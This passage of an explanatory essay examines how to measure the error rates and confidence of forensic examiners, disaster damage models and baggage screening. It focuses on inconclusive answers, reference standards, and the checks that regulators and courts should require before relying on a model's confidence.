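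*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) later found that examiners used all seven points of the scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident ratings. In both groups, confidence was still related to accuracy. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test and forensic examiners scored 90%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study included only seven super-recognisers, too few to show that the two groups are equally good.

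### Fingerprints and the "inconclusive" answer

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person. They can identify the person as the source, exclude the person, or answer "inconclusive". They can also reject a print as too poor to compare. Researchers test examiners in "black-box" studies, which record their decisions but not how they reached them.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner was assigned 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, didn't know these proportions, and could not skip a pair. When the prints came from the same finger, 62.6% of responses were identifications, 4.2% were wrong exclusions and 17.5% were inconclusive;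 in the other 15.8%, the examiner rejected the print. When the prints came from different fingers, 0.2% of responses were wrong identifications, 69.8% were exclusions and 12.9% were inconclusive; in the other 17.2%, the examiner rejected the print.

The error rate depends heavily on how the investigator counts the inconclusive answers. The table leaves out the rejected prints.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate, same finger | Error rate, different fingers |
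|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Left out | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 25.7% | 15.8% |
| Neither, reported separately | 5.0%, plus 20.8% inconclusive | 0.2%, plus 15.6% inconclusive |

Each treatment has had supporters. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that such studies almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews the alternatives. In 2016, a US presidential advisory council suggested leaving inconclusive answers out. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error if the evidence was good enough for a decision, which would put the error rate between those in the table's first and third rows. *The Neglected Error* (2024) supports part of their case, noting that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" instead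 of wrongly excluding someone can make the false-negative rate look lower than it should.

Others reply that "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source of the print, so it can't be true or false. Swofford and colleagues, who work at the US standards agency NIST, agree, but they don't think error rates alone are enough. A method that always yields "inconclusive" has no errors but is useless. They recommend publishing the share of each answer separately for same-source and different-source pairs. They also ask whether each answer was appropriate, meaning the examiner followed the method's written criteria. NIST reports that the Texas Forensic Science Commission supports these recommendations.

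Publishing every outcome is the best of these options because readers can then calculate any of the other rates and work out how strong the evidence from an inconclusive answer is. In the fingerprint study, inconclusive answers were about 1.4 times as common for the same finger as for different fingers (17.5% against 12.9%), so they were weak evidence of a match. Examiners also compare cartridge cases to identify a gun, and Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that inconclusive answers were more common when the cases came from different guns. An AI model's abstentions could be more common when a finding is present or when it is absent, and an investigator should measure which.

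It is harder to judge whether an inconclusive answer was appropriate, because fingerprint examiners rely on expertise instead of a numerical standard. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after seven months without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute disagreement between examiners partly to personal thresholds, and conclude that the three categories of identification, exclusion and inconclusive don't represent examiners' opinions precisely. A graded rating would preserve more information about those opinions.

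Combining grades of confidence can also change an error rate. In a handwriting study, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and answered 114 times that the writer was definitely the same, which the researchers reported as a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, raised this to 3.6% by leaving out inconclusive answers, and to 8.2% by also counting "probably the same writer" as an error. In *Reply to Kukucka*, the original researchers (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) corrected the last figure to 9.3% but objected to treating it as the only error rate. A court that hears only "definitely" needs the rate of wrong "definitely" answers, while one that also hears "probably" needs the error rate for each grade.

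One examiner made most of the wrong identifications in the 2025 fingerprint study, so the 0.2% rate might have been much lower or higher with a different group of examiners. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, but other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. A second independent examiner would therefore probably catch a wrong identification more reliably than a wrong exclusion.

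The prints in that study came from searches of a large FBI database, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. If software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, searching a database of 10 million people will produce about ten false matches. A confidence level tested on a small database would be far too high for a search that large. The examiners in the study showed no increase in false identifications compared with earlier work on a smaller database, but software that acts without an examiner would need its own test.

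### Grading damage from above

After a hurricane or an earthquake, agencies use satellite and drone images to decide where to send help. An inspector's visit is the best reference standard for a damaged building, but visits are slow and agencies often can't share the results. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) identified 11 data sets for training damage models and found that all of them had labels based only on images.

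Researchers compared satellite labels with drone labels for 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes, using the same scale of no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. The labels disagreed for 29% of buildings even when the researchers picked the satellite view that best matched the drone label. Satellite labels generally showed less damage. Labels from two satellite views of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, probably partly because reviewers looked at all the satellite views of a building together. An investigator who had only satellite images might mistake this consistency for accuracy, when the damage may be invisible at that resolution.

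Labels based on drone images can be wrong too, because flooding may not be visible from above. According to a National Academies report cited by Manzini and colleagues, people misjudged damage in drone images after Hurricane Laura in Louisiana, and repairable houses were demolished as a result.

Readers in this field often have much less training than radiologists. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied labels from 187 annotators, 172 of them high-school students with about seven minutes of instruction. For satellite images, the annotators spent a median of under two seconds on each building outline. A reviewer checked the labels, and a committee then made the final decision. The committee changed 37% of the original satellite labels. After the reviewer's check, it changed 21% of the satellite labels, compared with 7% for drone images. Most of these later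 changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone.

These figures measure revision rather than error, because the committee's members could see the earlier labels and their own label was not verified. The procedure also gave each building one final label, without the independent votes that a test of confidence needs.

The categories are also unstable. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) merges minor and major damage into one class because they are hard to tell apart in aerial images. This should make the labels more reliable, but a model trained on them can't help an agency that pays different amounts for minor and major damage.

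Some scores from building-damage models are easy to mistake for confidence. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft software that trains a small model for each new disaster. One of its two methods reports the share of a building's pixels that the model classifies as damaged. A model could give a score of 30% because it has classified about a third of the roof as gone with high confidence, so the score is not a 30% chance of damage. An investigator can turn the score into a probability by checking how often buildings with similar scores are actually damaged.

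After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the software's assessment of Black River in Jamaica had an estimated sensitivity of 96%, and an estimated 82% of the buildings it marked as damaged were damaged. Analysts made these estimates from the imagery, for visible buildings only. The software marked 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings as unknown because cloud hid them. After a 2023 tornado in Mississippi, a check against field data showed a sensitivity of 80%, and 86% of the buildings marked as damaged were damaged.

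A small study suggests how much the source of the reference standard could matter. In *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) tested two models on hospitals and dialysis centres after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Each model found only three of the seven damaged facilities. The Microsoft model found all three damaged hospitals, where the standard was two people's reading of satellite images, but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, where the standard was information from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. Seven facilities are too few to establish the cause, and the two kinds of building may differ in size, but this pattern would also appear if the model and the people reading the images made the same errors.

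Ground surveys also have to happen quickly. In Toamasina, Madagascar, Robinson and colleagues estimated that 55% of the larger buildings were damaged in February 2026 and 43% in a follow-up of part of the city six weeks later. Repairs or model errors could explain the change, and an inspector who arrived in April could not tell whether a building's February label had been right.

### Screening baggage

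Airport screeners decide within seconds from an X-ray image whether a bag might contain a prohibited item. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, flagged bags get a second check, typically a hand search and a test for traces of explosives. This check can serve as a reference standard, but only for flagged bags, which creates the same verification bias as when only patients with suspicious findings receive a biopsy.

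Real threats are also extremely rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that people then look at fewer of the objects in each image. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. Software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag, and soon tells the screener whether their answer was right. This increases the number of targets and lets airports measure screeners' performance.

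Testing a model requires images with inserted threats, because good calibration on ordinary bags is almost no evidence that the model can detect threats. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon. A model that calls every bag harmless with 99.999% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never finds a weapon. With inserted threats, the investigator can measure how many the model misses at the confidence level that would let a bag through. Even if the model misses none, the investigator needs 299 such images to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

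Time pressure makes airport screeners' confidence harder to record. They usually make a yes-or-no decision, and a 100-point scale would slow the queue. A study could use three buttons for "clear", "unsure" and "search", with the same time limit as at the airport. If it gave screeners a minute per bag, it would measure a different task from the one the model might take over.

The most serious difference from radiology is that an attacker can choose how to pack the bag. Suppose a model detects 98% of inserted threats and misses the other 2% because they lie flat under a laptop. The 98% detection rate is accurate for threats packed like those in the test. An attacker who discovers the weakness can reduce that rate to zero by packing every threat that way, and the model will be as confident as before that the bag is harmless.

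### What an overseer should demand

Before a model's confidence is used to decide who looks at an image, an overseer such as a regulator or a court should require checks on a random sample of the cases that no human would otherwise see. Suppose a damage model confidently marks 10,000 buildings as intact, and inspectors visit 200 of them and find damage to 10. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9%, so the model may have missed 270 to 900 damaged buildings. A hospital can check a sample of its cases with CT scans, though these cost money and expose patients to radiation. An airport would have to open an impractical number of bags to find a real bomb, so it must rely mostly on inserted images of bombs. A forensic laboratory can mix test prints from known people into its ordinary work without telling the examiners.

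If verification is impossible, the supplier can at most claim that the model predicts what experts would answer. That may justify using the model to choose which cases need a second expert, but it does not justify removing the first expert.

The overseer should also ask for every outcome, including abstentions and handovers, at the threshold the model will use, because a model that abstains often can still have a low error rate. This is practical in all four fields as long as the test set has verified answers. For satellite images, the report should include the buildings under cloud, because if the model can judge only 40% of a town's buildings, people still need to inspect the rest.

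The method also requires evidence about the people who will receive the difficult cases, since a handover helps only if they are sufficiently more accurate than the model. Radiology departments and fingerprint laboratories have trained specialists who can read the test cases independently, although the overseer should expect fingerprint examiners to have different thresholds. A disaster agency that relies on volunteers may first have to train them, and an airport should test its screeners at normal working speed.

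The categories should match the decisions that depend on them. Experts may answer more consistently when asked whether a building needs an inspector today than when asked whether its damage is minor or major. If independent experts still can't agree on a category after seeing better evidence, the model's confidence in it should not decide who gets help. Unclear categories are less of a problem for fingerprints, because two prints either came from the same finger or did not.

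Where someone may try to deceive the model, the overseer should require that people who know how it works try to fool it, and that humans check some cases regardless of its confidence. If screeners inspect a random 10% of the bags that a model clears, an attacker who can always fool the model still faces a 10% chance that a person will inspect the bag. In radiology, a much smaller random sample may be enough because it only needs to measure errors, not deter anyone.

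The threshold also needs oversight. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that forensic examiners who change their threshold because of other evidence in a case should at least disclose the change, since it affects the risk of error. A court should likewise know the threshold of any software that produced a match. An airport should disclose its threshold to the regulator but not to passengers.

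Finally, approval should lapse when the images or the model change substantially. A hospital that updates its software once a year can manage this, but it is much harder for HASTE, which trains a new model for each disaster, so nobody can test the finished model in advance. An overseer could approve the procedure on past disasters and require a quick check of sampled buildings in each new one. Until that check is complete, people can reasonably use the model's confidence to choose which buildings to look at first, but they should not take a building off the list because the model labels it "intact" with high confidence.
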